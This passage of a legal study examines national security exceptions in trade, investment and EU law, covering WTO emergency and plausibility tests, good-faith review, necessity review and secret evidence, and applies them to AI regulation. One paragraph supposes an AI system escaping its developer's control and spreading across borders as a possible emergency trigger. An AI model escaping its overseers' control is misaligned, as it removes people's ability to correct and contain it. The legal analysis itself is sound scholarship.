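The text does support requiring exceptional gravity. "War or other emergency" suggests an emergency comparable in gravity to war, and the French and Spanish texts include the word "grave". The drafting history also counts against the American definition. According to the same commentary, American officials in the 1940s worried that "international emergency" would cover economic emergencies, and that concern led to the final wording.

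The breakdown test is harder to find in the text. Grave tension between states often exists while their embassies stay open. The French dictionary definition describes something that threatens to break, which is closer to the panel's "near-breakdown" than to a completed breakdown. Latent hostility may fall short of both. The drafting history also makes the test harder to support. An American proposal of 1946 covered "war or imminent threat of war", but the defence departments rejected "imminent threat of war" as too restrictive because they wanted governments to have room to prepare before a war was certain.

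When the Dutch delegate asked in 1947 what an emergency was, the American delegate gave the example of the United States before it entered the Second World War, when it was controlling its trade because of the fighting in Europe. The panel could fit this example into its test because relations among the European states had broken down. But the United States was preparing for a danger that had not yet reached it, and panels will miss that kind of case if they look mainly for a breakdown in relations between the parties.

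Listed circumstances may also encourage governments to escalate disputes. The commentary asks what it means to reject a security claim because a government "did not do enough to fracture international relations". In January 2023, the American ambassador to the WTO similarly objected that a member "cannot be expected to wait until it is too late to act". Under this test, a government that wants to limit trade in one sensitive product and keep talking to its rival has a weaker claim than one that closes its embassy. But the panel said it would judge each case on its facts, so a later panel could give more weight to military threats and less to diplomatic ties.

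Neither ruling on the American measures is binding. Kobayashi (2024) notes in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products* that the American appeal prevented adoption of the ruling in China's steel case. USTR's *Origin Marking Requirement* still lists the Hong Kong dispute as pending.

In August 2023, another panel report touched on Article XXI, in a dispute over Chinese duties on American goods. The panel had to classify the American steel tariffs and found, as the steel panel had, that the United States had imposed them "pursuant to" Article XXI. The WTO's rules on safeguards, the restrictions that a state may use against a damaging surge of imports, therefore did not apply to the tariffs, even though the security defence for them had failed. Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues find this hard to defend, because much the same evidence was enough to classify the tariffs as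 security measures but not to justify them. The 2023 report was also appealed. Dinh (2026), in *Determining an emergency in international relations when invoking the security exception*, still takes the origin marking ruling as the main guide to what an emergency is.

### "When" but not "how"

Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues also criticise the order in which panels work. A panel first asks whether the state acted in time of war or emergency. If it did not, the case ends without anyone examining what the state was trying to protect or how its measure would help. They object that the evidence of an emergency may be secret, and that "national security" covers aims so different that a panel cannot tell a security measure from protectionism until the government states its aim.

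They use trade economics to show why the aim matters. A country may want to produce more of a good domestically, perhaps because its army needs working factories. A subsidy to producers achieves this at a lower cost than a tariff, because consumers can still buy imports at the world price. If the country wants to depend less on imports, a tariff is the better tool, because it reduces consumption as well as raising domestic output.

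Suppose that at price *p* domestic firms supply *p*/2 units and consumers demand *a* − *p*/2, and that the world price is *w*. A tariff of *t* raises the domestic price to *w* + *t*, so imports are *a* − *w* − *t*. A subsidy of *s* per unit raises only what producers receive, so imports are *a* − *w* − *s*/2. The subsidy therefore has to be twice as large as the tariff to reduce imports by the same amount.

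The panel in the steel case could have used this analysis. If the United States mainly wanted its plants to run at 80% of capacity, a subsidy would have served it better than a tariff, and it would have needed to explain why it chose a tariff. If it wanted to rely less on foreign steel, the tariff made sense. The panel never asked the United States to choose between these aims.

Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues argue that panels should require a rational connection between the measure and a clearly stated aim. One objection is that Article XXI(b) leaves the choice of means to the state, so a panel that compared tariffs with subsidies would in effect be reviewing necessity. The text also implies that panels should check the listed circumstances before the means, because a measure taken outside those circumstances has no defence under the article, however well it suits its purpose. Panels do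 examine the means once they have found an emergency, as the Saudi ruling shows.

The reply is convincing about what the GATT says. The criticism is more useful to someone writing a new exemption, who can require the government to name its aim at the start. But that requirement should be added to the list of circumstances, because a government can state a security aim for almost any industrial policy and show some connection between the two. Without the list, it could rely on the exemption permanently.

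### AI measures under the emergency heading

A government that bans foreign AI services in breach of its commitments under the WTO's services agreement might defend the ban by claiming an emergency in international relations. Whether that defence succeeds depends on the threat the government fears.

A lasting technological rivalry would probably not qualify as an emergency. An emergency is a situation outside the ordinary course of events that calls for urgent action, and a competition that continues for decades is hard to describe that way, even if both states believe, perhaps rightly, that the leader in AI will dominate the other militarily. The 2019 panel excluded ordinary political and economic conflict, and the origin marking panel excluded most serious tension as well. Rivals that still exchange ambassadors and billions of dollars' worth of goods are far from a breakdown in relations.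 The answer would change if the rivalry led to a naval blockade or a military standoff, because the government could cite that event without having to prove anything about AI.

A model that can find flaws in software could be used tomorrow to attack a hospital or a power grid. But the origin marking panel held at paragraph 7.281 that an emergency must directly concern relations between states, and the existence of such a model does not. A ban adopted because the model has appeared abroad, before anyone has misused it, would probably fall outside the heading. The heading could apply if a foreign state used the model in a major attack, and the victim and its allies responded by imposing sanctions and expelling diplomats.

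The test has a practical advantage in that second situation, because victims of cyberattacks often cannot prove who was responsible without revealing how they know. Under paragraph 7.308, a panel would not need to decide who was responsible. It would examine the damage to relations, and the sanctions and expulsions would be public evidence of that damage. The test does not help a government that discovers an intrusion and deals with it quietly, which may be the more sensible course.

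A feared loss of control over an AI system fits the heading worst of all. The danger comes from the system, which may have been built at home, and the steel panel gave no weight to evidence of a domestic problem. The feared event has also not happened yet, and even a real incident might not count. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and spread across borders, governments might work together closely to contain it. Their relations would then improve while the danger grew, so there would be no emergency under the breakdown test. The heading would apply more readily if one state refused to shut down a dangerous system and others threatened force.

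A government in this position could instead rely on the exception for human life in Article XX, but a panel would then review whether the measure was necessary. That burden is heavier than the one Article XXI imposes once an emergency exists, though it may be reasonable for a safety measure based on a forecast.

In all three cases, the problem is the heading, not the use of a list. The GATT lists circumstances that mattered to its drafters in 1947. An AI rule that copied its wording would omit most of the dangers governments now cite, and a court applying it would have to assess the state of diplomatic relations. A list written for AI could refer to events involving the systems themselves, such as a confirmed intrusion into a power grid or a model running outside its developer's control. Much of the evidence would be in company logs and classified reports, so a court would find these events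 harder to check than a war.

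## Good-faith review of the state's own judgment

The panel in the Russian transit case let Russia judge whether its measures were necessary, because the words "which it considers" would otherwise have no legal effect (paragraph 7.146). The panel still had to check that Russia was sincere, and it worked out a way to do so without access to the government's files.

### Naming the interest and explaining it

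Russia wanted complete freedom to define its essential security interests, while Ukraine wanted the WTO panel to define them. The panel took a middle position, describing these interests as those relating to the "quintessential functions of the state", which are protecting territory and people from external threats and keeping law and public order at home (7.130). Within that description, each state generally defines its own interests, because threats differ between countries and change over time (7.131).

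A state must act in good faith when it decides what counts as an essential security interest. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to interpret and perform treaties in good faith, and the panel concluded that a state may not use the security exception to get around its obligations (7.132–7.133). The panel gave the example of a state that takes trade interests it had agreed to pursue within the WTO system and relabels them as essential security interests.

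The ruling requires a state to articulate its security interests well enough to "demonstrate their veracity" (7.134), so that a panel can check its sincerity. How much the state must explain depends on the emergency (7.135). If there is fighting across the border, its concern for its territory is obvious, and a brief explanation is enough. The further the situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the less obvious the security interest is, and the more specific the state must be.

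Russia explained very little, though it did mention unrest and refugees near its border. The panel considered the emergency very close to the "hard core" of war, so it found this explanation "minimally satisfactory" (7.137). It also noted that Russia had adopted its 2016 restrictions under a 2006 law that lets the president impose economic sanctions when the country's Security Council proposes them. This was useful evidence of sincerity because it showed that Russian leaders had treated the matter as a threat before Ukraine complained to the WTO.

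A government that restricts AI systems in peacetime would be at the other end of this scale. It would have to name a particular danger, such as a foreign intelligence service reading what civil servants type into a chatbot, and could not refer only to national security or technological leadership.

### The plausibility test

The panel then examined the connection between the measures and the interests. The plausibility test requires that the measures be "not implausible as measures protective of these interests" (7.138). Because of the double negative, the government does not have to prove that its measure works, or even that it probably works. It loses only if the panel cannot see how a government could have adopted the measure for the reason given. In applying the test, the panel considered whether the restrictions were "so remote from, or unrelated to" the emergency that a security purpose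 was implausible (7.139).

Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel agreed that Russia had responded directly to the agreement's entry into force, but called this "only a partial explanation" (7.141). Ukraine's choice of the EU over the Russian-led bloc was closely connected to the events that led to the emergency (7.142).

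The case also covered older bans from November 2014, which stopped certain foods from crossing Russia by way of Belarus. Russia had banned imports of these foods from countries that sanctioned it over the conflict, and it wanted to prevent evasion. The panel accepted that these bans were connected to the conflict too. It did not think that some continued trade along parts of the Ukrainian border made the security purpose implausible (7.145).

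### Why one Saudi measure passed and another failed

The panel in Qatar's case against Saudi Arabia adopted the test with little argument of its own. *Saudi Arabia-IP Rights and the security exception* (2020), a post on a trade law blog, points out that the panel noted that both parties and most third parties agreed, then restated the earlier interpretation and applied it. Saudi Arabia said it had "no problem with the good faith test". The United Arab Emirates, which supported Saudi Arabia, described plausibility as "a very low bar".

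Saudi Arabia described its interest as protection "from the dangers of terrorism and extremism". Qatar objected that this was vague, and that a dispute so far from war called for more precision. The WTO panel saw no basis for demanding more detail (7.281). It used the explanation mainly as a benchmark for testing the measures, and added that a trade panel is not well placed to decide which security interests are essential. This weakened the requirement from 2019, when the transit panel had wanted enough detail to show that the interest was real. The Saudi panel wanted only enough to look for a link between the measures and the interest.

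The panel also had to decide whether to test Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar as a whole or measure by measure. Saudi Arabia defended the break as a whole, and the Emirates argued that a panel "cannot parse out the individual measures" within it. The European Union replied that concrete measures would then escape scrutiny as part of a "nebulous" overall action. The panel separately tested the two measures that breached the intellectual property agreement. This choice probably decided the case, because a complete break in relations is easy to connect with accusations of terrorism, and a single test would have excused both measures.

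One measure prevented beIN, the Qatari broadcaster, from hiring Saudi lawyers. Saudi Arabia had set out to end all contact between Saudis and Qataris. It had banned Qataris from entering the country and expelled those already there, so the panel found it plausible that Saudi Arabia would also stop its law firms from representing them (7.286). The timing also fitted, because Saudi news outlets announced the measures against showing sympathy for Qatar the day after Saudi Arabia broke off relations. Qatar itself had called the instruction to lawyers "a natural application" of those measures. The panel did not consider whether preventing beIN from hiring lawyers improved security.

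The other measure was the failure to prosecute the pirate broadcaster beoutQ, which the panel could not connect to the policy of ending contact. A prosecution would not have required anyone in Saudi Arabia to deal with beIN or any other Qatari (7.289). Foreign rights holders, including the European football association UEFA and BBC Studios, had already sent the authorities evidence. The piracy also harmed these rights holders, who were not part of the dispute (7.291). Neither government had suggested a direct link between the failure to prosecute and the break in relations, and the panel found no connection in time or logic (7.292). It concluded that a security purpose was implausible.

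Qatar had claimed that Saudi Arabia's real aim was to build up its own media industry. The panel did not need to decide whether that was true. The main advantage of the test is that a tribunal can reject a security claim based on observable facts, without internal documents or a finding that the government lied. But a government can also prepare for the test. If Saudi Arabia had announced in June 2017 that it would no longer protect any Qatari property, it could have presented the failure to prosecute as part of that policy. The harm to other countries' companies would then have been the main evidence against its security claim.

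### What France had to show in Djibouti v. France

The International Court of Justice applied good-faith review to a self-judging clause in *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), eleven years before the transit ruling. In 2004 a judge in Djibouti asked France for the file of its investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, a French magistrate. A 1986 convention obliged the two countries to help each other in criminal cases, but a state could refuse if it "considers" that helping would be likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

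Sophie Clément, the French investigating judge, refused to release the file, which contained declassified intelligence documents. She wrote that releasing it would seriously compromise France's fundamental interests and the safety of its agents.

Djibouti accepted that France had wide discretion but argued that France had to use it reasonably and in good faith. The court agreed that good faith limits even a "very considerable discretion" (paragraph 145). It relied on Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, which the transit panel later cited too, and on its predecessor's rulings from 1926 and 1932. France had to show that its reasons were among those allowed by its convention with Djibouti, and that the person who refused Djibouti's request had the authority to do so under French law.

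France showed both. A French appeal court had ruled that the decision belonged to the investigating judge alone. Protecting intelligence documents was clearly a security reason. The International Court of Justice remarked that Judge Clément had not explained why France could not send part of the file, but it did not hold this against France (148).

The convention also required a state to give reasons for any refusal. France's ambassador had written only that France was "not in a position to comply with this request". France said an earlier letter had cited the security clause, but it could not prove it had sent the letter. The court held that France had breached the duty to give reasons, and that citing the clause would not have been enough anyway, because "some brief further explanation was called for" (152). An explanation lets the refusing state support its claim of good faith, and it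 may help the other state change its request.

France could still rely on the security clause. The court treated the two provisions as separate obligations and found nothing in the convention that made one depend on the other (156). A duty to explain is a weak safeguard if a government can ignore it and keep the exemption.

One member of the court, Keith (2008), reached the same result in *Declaration of Judge Keith* but wanted a more searching review. He argued that good faith also forbids a state to act for an improper purpose or on irrelevant grounds. Clément appeared to have held it against Djibouti that one of its officials had ignored a witness summons, which had nothing to do with French security. Clément also had not considered withholding only the 25 sensitive papers, about 50 pages in a file of 35 volumes, although the defence minister had not opposed a partial release.

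Keith argued that good-faith review leaves the security assessment to the state. That is right as long as the court checks only whether the official considered a partial release. If the court decides for itself that a partial release would have been enough, it is reviewing necessity.

### One measure divided by purpose

Unlike the clauses in the Russian, Saudi and French cases, the one in *CC/Devas v. India* did not contain the word "considers". Devas, a company in Bangalore, had a contract with Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, to use satellite capacity in the S-band, a range of radio frequencies. In 2011 the Indian cabinet's security committee decided that the government needed the spectrum for strategic purposes, and Antrix annulled the contract. Three Mauritian shareholders of Devas sued under the investment treaty between India and Mauritius. Article 11(3) of that treaty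 preserves each state's right to take action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests".

According to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018), the tribunal held in 2016 that the clause was not self-judging because it lacked explicit words giving the state full discretion. But India did not have to prove that its action was necessary, since the clause required only that the action be directed to security. The dispute was therefore about whether the government acted because its forces needed the spectrum, or invented that need so that Antrix could leave the contract on good terms.

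A majority of the tribunal found that security explained part of the decision, and that a reasonable allocation for India's essential security interests would be at most 60% of the spectrum allotted to the claimants. It allowed the exception for that share and treated the other 40% as an expropriation. The Indian government defended its decision as "well reasoned, valid and proper" and stressed that it would owe compensation for only 40% of the investment's value, according to Millennium Post's *Devas-Antrix deal*.

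India would probably have won outright under the WTO's plausibility test, because an army plausibly needs radio spectrum. The *Devas* majority went further and examined how much of the measure served that need. This approach works better against a government that adds commercial aims to a real security purpose. But the treaty contains no percentages, so the majority had to estimate how much spectrum the armed forces could reasonably need. In practice, that is close to the necessity review that the clause did not require.

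Deutsche Telekom, another investor in Devas, challenged the same decision under India's treaty with Germany, whose security exception covers measures only "to the extent necessary". India's security defence failed completely. According to IISD, the tribunal saw no indication that the security committee had allocated the spectrum to the military, and it noted repeated references to "societal" as well as "strategic" needs.

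Dividing a measure by purpose could suit AI systems that have several uses. If an interior ministry uses one face recognition system to find terrorism suspects and to catch people who travel without a ticket, a court could exempt the first use and apply the ordinary rules to the second. This works for rules about use, such as who may search the database and when, but less well for rules about the system itself, such as a requirement to test it for errors, because both uses rely on the same model.

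### The signs of bad faith

These rulings infer bad faith from outward signs, and the consequences varied widely.

| Sign | Ruling | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A trade interest relabelled as a security interest | Russia, transit (7.133) | The panel gave this as an example and found no evidence of it |
| An explanation too vague for the emergency claimed | Russia, transit (7.134–7.137) | Russia narrowly passed |
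| No link between the measure and the emergency | Saudi Arabia (7.292–7.293) | The defence failed for that measure |
| Harm to outsiders with no part in the dispute | Saudi Arabia (7.291) | The panel counted it against Saudi Arabia |
| Reasons outside the clause, or a decision by someone without authority | *Djibouti v. France* (145–148) | France passed on both points |
| Refusal without an explanation | *Djibouti v. France* (149–156) | France breached a separate duty but kept the exception |
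| Civilian purposes within a security measure | *CC/Devas v. India* | India lost protection for 40% of the spectrum |

Judge Keith's two additional signs of bad faith are reliance on irrelevant grounds and failure to consider a narrower measure. They rest on his authority alone, but they may be the most useful signs for national courts, which can often obtain the records of how an official reached a decision.

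### Is the test circular?

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, argue that the transit panel's assessment of plausibility was circular. The panel counted Ukraine's turn towards the EU among the events that led to the emergency, then found that restrictions prompted by that turn were connected with the emergency. On this reasoning, almost anything Russia did to Ukrainian trade after 2014 would have passed, including a measure meant only to punish Ukraine for joining a rival market. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen found obvious economic motives for the restrictions and suggest that a stricter test, like the one under Article XX, may have been warranted.

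The objection exposes a weakness in the ruling. The test in paragraph 7.138 is whether a measure could protect the stated interest, but in paragraph 7.139 it becomes whether the measure relates to the emergency, which is much easier to show. The panel did have a more direct argument, since the 2016 rules diverted Ukrainian goods from a border whose security was in doubt (7.144). That argument is weaker for the 2014 bans, which applied to goods arriving through Belarus.

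Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen also offer a reply, which is that the panel's findings fit the legal design of Article XXI(b), because it lets the state judge whether a measure is necessary. Evidence of an economic motive does not rule out a security motive, since governments often restrict trade to weaken an opponent. The Saudi ruling also shows that a measure can fail even when a government takes it during an emergency and it harms the other side. The circularity is therefore a fault in how the transit panel applied the test, and a later panel could avoid it by keeping to the wording of paragraph 7.138.

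### Is it too easy to pass?

Panels in two disputes have applied the plausibility test to five measures, and all passed except the failure to prosecute beoutQ. The doctoral thesis *A Study of the Conformity of the U.S. Export Controls* (Hong, 2021) argues that the transit ruling leaves states so much discretion that it cannot prevent abuse. It proposes a necessity test instead, in which a panel would weigh the importance of the interest, the measure's contribution to it and the effect on trade, and then look for less restrictive alternatives.

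One reply is that a loose test can still catch a badly matched measure. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a blog post published the day the ruling came out in April 2019, predicted that the American steel tariffs might fail the test. The post argued that American military operations abroad would count as an emergency, but that the United States would find it very difficult to connect the tariffs to them. The steel panel never reached this step, but the prediction shows how an unrelated measure becomes harder to justify when a government has to name a more specific danger.

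A necessity test also conflicts with the words "it considers", but the drafters of a new AI rule need not copy those words, and they have good reason to require more than plausibility. Suppose a government bans a foreign chatbot because it fears that a foreign intelligence service will read officials' messages. Under a plausibility test, a ban on ministry computers would pass easily. A nationwide ban would probably pass too, because officials also have private phones, even if its main effect was to give the market to a domestic company. The government would fail the test only if it made an obvious mistake, such as exempting another foreign chatbot that sent the same data to the same place.

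Any good-faith test also depends on what the government is willing to reveal. Russia invoked its right under Article XXI(a) to withhold information, and, as Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen note, the panel never considered whether it did so in good faith. They point to a 1991 proposal by the legal scholar Michael Hahn, under which a panel should make every effort to obtain the facts, and a state that still refuses to provide them could lose the protection of the exception. This would give governments a strong reason to explain themselves, but it would also force a government with a genuine secret to choose between revealing it and losing the case.

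## Necessity review and secret evidence in European courts

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, makes governments prove that a security measure was necessary. The EU treaties contain much the same self-judging language as the GATT, so the wording alone does not explain the stricter review.

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The exceptions are in Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 346(1)(a) lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, as Article XXI(a) of the GATT does. Article 346(1)(b) lets a state take the measures "it considers necessary" to protect those interests, but only in connection with arms, munitions and war material. These measures must not harm competition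 in goods that are not specifically military.

Unlike the GATT, the EU treaties expressly provide for judicial control. Under Article 348, the European Commission or another member state can bring suspected misuse of Article 346 directly to the Court, which rules in private.

Governments have argued that Article 4(2) puts security measures outside EU law altogether. The question arose again when Estonia, citing national security, acted against Huawei equipment in the network of Elisa, which Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court* describes as a mid-sized Baltic operator. In March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, whose opinions do not bind the Court of Justice of the European Union, advised that EU telecommunications law still applied. The law website MediaLaws reports that she relied on the Court's judgment in *Protectus*, which repeats that a security purpose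 does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. According to the Court's summary of her opinion, *Advocate General Ćapeta* (2026), states may exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a risk, but the exclusion must be proportionate. Article 4(2) therefore lets each government decide how to protect its country, but the government cannot decide whether EU law applies to the measures it chooses.

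### What Austria had to prove

The Court placed the burden of proof on governments in 1999, in a case about Spain's exemption of arms purchases from value added tax. Spain said its armed forces needed the exemption. The Court pointed out that a government that taxes its own arms purchases gets nearly all the money back, and found that Spain had not shown the exemption to be necessary.

*Commission v. Austria* (C-187/16) shows how far this review can go. Austria had privatised its state printing office but still required federal bodies to have passports, identity cards, driving licences and similar documents printed there. Under EU procurement law, Austria would normally have had to let other companies compete for the work.

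In *Commission v Austria*, Austria relied on the security clauses in the EU's procurement directives, not on Article 346. Advocate General Kokott (2017) treated the clauses and the article as expressions of one principle. Kokott accepted that states have wide discretion to define their security interests, and that forged passports or leaks about how passports are made could threaten Austria's interests (paragraphs 47–51). But in Kokott's view, Austria also had to prove that it needed to exclude every other printer (paragraph 54).

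Austria argued that a single printer is easier to monitor, but this was a reason to give the contract to one company at a time, not always to the same company (57). It also argued that its inspectors had legal powers only over the former state printer. Kokott replied that Austria could extend those powers to any company that did such work in the country, and could require the company to process the data there and keep it from foreign authorities (63).

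Austria's third reason was trust, because it feared that foreign companies might have to cooperate with their home countries' intelligence services (69). Kokott thought a state could legitimately worry about this, but Austria had not acted on the worry consistently. It had kept no special share in the printing office and had done nothing to stop foreign investors from buying it (70–71).

The Court reached the same result in March 2018. *Why call it essential national interest when you mean control*, a post on a procurement law blog, quotes the ruling's central requirement that a state show that competitive tendering could not have protected its interests (79). Austria's need for secrecy did not meet this requirement, because Austria could have bound the bidders to confidentiality (89–90).

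Austria would almost certainly have passed the WTO's plausibility test, since using a familiar printer is an obvious way to protect passport secrets. Necessity review allowed judges to accept that interest as real and still question an arrangement that also spared a domestic company from competition. A government that reserves its AI contracts for one national supplier would have to answer similar questions, including what would stop a foreign buyer from acquiring that supplier. The drawback is that judges have to assess alternative security arrangements, and the government has to deal with the damage if one of them later fails.

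### Data retention and the meaning of national security

The Court defined national security in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case named after a French digital rights group that had challenged its government's surveillance rules. French and Belgian law required telecoms companies to keep all users' traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where. Several governments argued that the EU's privacy directive for electronic communications did not apply because the data served national security.

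The Court held that the directive applies when the state orders a company to keep data or hand them over, but not when an intelligence service intercepts communications with its own equipment and places no duties on companies. On the same day, in *Privacy International*, the Court applied this rule to British powers to obtain bulk data for the intelligence agencies. *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) covers both judgments.

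In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) reads the rule as exempting only purely governmental activity, and argues that the AI Act departs from it. Security agencies may be unable to build AI systems without help from industry, so on this reading few of their systems would escape EU law. But the French, Belgian and British cases concerned duties that states had imposed on companies, so it is less clear that the rule covers a company that willingly sells a finished system to an intelligence service.

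The Court defines national security as the protection of the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society (135). This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures or directly threaten its population. Public security covers the general risk of tensions and disturbances, even serious ones (136). Under the ruling, reproduced by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) in *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18 / Judgment* (2020), national security can justify more serious intrusions than public security can.

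| What companies must keep | Aims that can justify it |
|---|---|
| Traffic and location data on all users | National security, during a serious threat |
| Traffic and location data on selected groups or areas | National security, serious crime, serious threats to public security |
| The internet address behind every connection | The same three aims |
| The identity of every user | National security, crime of any kind, public security |

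A government may order the retention of everyone's traffic and location data only if it has "sufficiently solid grounds" for believing that it faces a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable (137). The order may last only as long as strictly necessary, but the government can extend it if the threat persists. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that the threat exists and that the authorities are respecting the safeguards (139).

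The serious threat condition works like a listed circumstance that a court checks objectively, but it is broader than the GATT's emergency heading because it includes foreseeable threats and does not depend on a breakdown in relations between states. A government that expected an attack on its power grid could rely on the condition before any attack happened, provided it could show solid grounds for expecting one.

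The Court applied similar conditions to automated analysis, in which software searches all users' traffic data for patterns that suggest terrorism. The authorities may use it only during a serious threat, and a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities act against anyone. To track an individual in real time, they need a valid reason to suspect involvement in terrorism and prior approval from a court or independent body. In urgent cases, the court or body can review the tracking shortly after it begins.

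The line between national and public security is harder to draw than the table suggests. Vogiatzoglou notes that another EU law defines public security in similar terms, as involving a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The two then differ mostly in severity and timing, which are hard to apply when a company designs an AI system. The developer cannot know when a specific threat will fade into a general risk, which would bring the same use under different rules.

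Time limits have weaknesses too. France ordered general data retention for one year in October 2021, then renewed the order in 2022 and 2023. The government had to justify its claim of a threat again at each renewal, and opponents could challenge each new decision, but companies kept everyone's data throughout.

### Has the Court loosened the rule?

In 2022 the Court refused to weaken the distinction between crime and national security. In a case that arose from an Irish murder investigation, it held that even very serious crime could not justify the general retention of traffic and location data. In 2024 it was more lenient towards a French scheme against online copyright infringement. It allowed the authorities to identify people from their internet addresses, partly because companies could keep the different kinds of data strictly separate, which would prevent anyone from combining them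 into a picture of a person's private life.

In September 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed extending that reasoning. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would let states order general retention of traffic and location data for any purpose the privacy directive recognises, if technical barriers kept the categories apart and retention stayed within what was strictly necessary. The Belgian law in the case still failed this test because it did not require that separation.

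Digital rights campaigners Berthélémy and Lund (2026) criticise the opinion in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*. They also object that Belgium's supposedly targeted retention uses geographical criteria that cover almost the entire country. If the Court follows Szpunar, governments will have less reason to stretch the meaning of national security, since they could get similar data for lesser aims. But users would then depend on technical barriers, which could fail without their knowledge, for protection that they now get from the limit on permitted aims.

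### When the evidence is secret

A government cannot prove necessity without evidence, and it may have good reason to keep that evidence secret. WTO panels have had to rely largely on public facts when a state invoked Article XXI(a). National courts have more options because a judge can read a classified file without showing it to the other side.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, accepted such an arrangement in *Regner v. Czech Republic* (2017). The Czech authorities had withdrawn a senior defence official's security clearance. ACA-Europe's *Overview from 16/09 to 30/09/2017* (2017) records that the official never saw the decisive evidence, but that the court found no breach of the right to a fair trial. The Czech judges had been able to read all of it. Even so, a judge who hears only the government may miss an innocent explanation. For example,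 an official accused of meeting a foreign agent cannot explain the meeting without knowing which meeting the government means.

EU law gives the excluded person more protection. *ZZ* (C-300/11), decided in 2013, concerned a man with French and Algerian nationality whom Britain had refused entry because of alleged links to terrorism. A British tribunal had dismissed his appeal largely on secret evidence. The Court of Justice set out what a national judge must do in such a case.

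The judge first checks whether disclosure would harm security. The government must prove this, and the judge may not presume it. If the government fails to prove it but still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge must decide the case on the disclosed material alone. If secrecy is justified, the evidence can stay secret, but the person must learn the essence of the grounds. Matevžič (2026) emphasises in *Bukla (C-26/25)* that restrictions on the right to a remedy may go no further than strictly necessary.

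Suppose a government bars an AI company from public contracts because it believes a foreign intelligence service can alter the company's software through routine updates. If the company were told this essence of the grounds, it could show how it controls those updates, while the informant who reported the risk stayed anonymous. But in some cases even a one-sentence summary would reveal the source. *ZZ* makes no exception for those cases, so a government may have to give up the measure to protect the secret.

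A pending case concerns Lithuania's exclusion of a car supplier and a railway equipment supplier from public tenders over alleged security risks. Advocate General Andrea Biondi advised that each company should learn at least the substance of the decision, while the judge should see all the evidence, including the classified parts (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Biondi*, 2026). He added that the evidence must be recent enough to reflect the current threat. That requirement would be useful in cases involving AI suppliers, whose owners and products can change within months.

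In July 2026 the Court of Justice considered what should happen if the authorities refuse to cooperate. Ancsy (2026) reports the case in *Sérti az uniós jogot, ha egy tagállam indokolás nélküli állásfoglalás alapján hoz*. A foreign footballer who had lived in Hungary since 2005 and had a Hungarian partner and two Hungarian children applied for permanent residence in 2020. A security agency declared the player a threat without giving reasons, and the immigration authority ordered expulsion and a ten-year ban.

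The immigration authority could not see the classified information either. Matevžič, whose organisation litigates such cases, explains that Hungarian law made the agency's opinion binding, so nobody outside the agency weighed the threat against the effect on the family. The Court held that EU law forbids an expulsion based solely on a binding, unreasoned opinion. EU law does not require giving judges the power to order access to classified information, but they must be able to draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose it. This is a milder version of Hahn's 1991 proposal for the GATT, because the government can keep its secret but risks making its case look weaker.

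### Special advocates and closed hearings

In Britain, a 1997 law on immigration appeals allows a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, to read the secret material and challenge it on the excluded person's behalf. After reading it, the special advocate normally cannot discuss the case with that person. The Strasbourg court held in 2009 that a special advocate can make up for secrecy only if the person knows enough about the allegations to give useful instructions. A special advocate therefore works best when the person also receives the disclosure that *ZZ* requires.

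A dispute between Apple and the British government shows how such a procedure works for a technology company. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to remain able to assist with surveillance. The government argued that even confirming whether Apple had received a notice would damage national security. Apple and several campaign groups replied that the public already knew.

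Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges who heard the case, describe a hearing in three parts. Everyone attended the first, but the tribunal excluded the campaign groups from the second and both the groups and Apple from the third. In each closed part, counsel to the tribunal made the arguments that supported the absent parties. The judges wrote three judgments, two of them secret.

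Closed procedures can still lead to disclosure. In 2025 the government asked the same tribunal to hide the identities of the parties and the subject of Apple's first claim, and the tribunal refused after a partly closed hearing. But parties excluded from a closed hearing can't check whether counsel missed a technical point their own engineers would have noticed.

### British national security certificates

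Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 exempts personal data from many of its rules where national security requires it. Under section 27, a minister can sign a certificate stating that an exemption is, or was, required, and this certificate is conclusive evidence of that fact. The certificate can describe the data in general terms and apply to future processing.

There are two ways to challenge a certificate. A person directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, which can quash the certificate if the minister lacked reasonable grounds for issuing it. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it examines whether the decision was lawful and reasonable and does not make a new one. In a dispute over particular data, another party can argue that a generally worded certificate does not cover that data.

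The appeal has succeeded at least once, under similar provisions in an earlier Act. In 2001 a tribunal quashed a certificate that had allowed MI5, the domestic security service, to refuse to tell Norman Baker, a member of Parliament, whether it held data about him. The certificate was unreasonably wide because it exempted MI5 from considering whether answering an individual request would cause harm.

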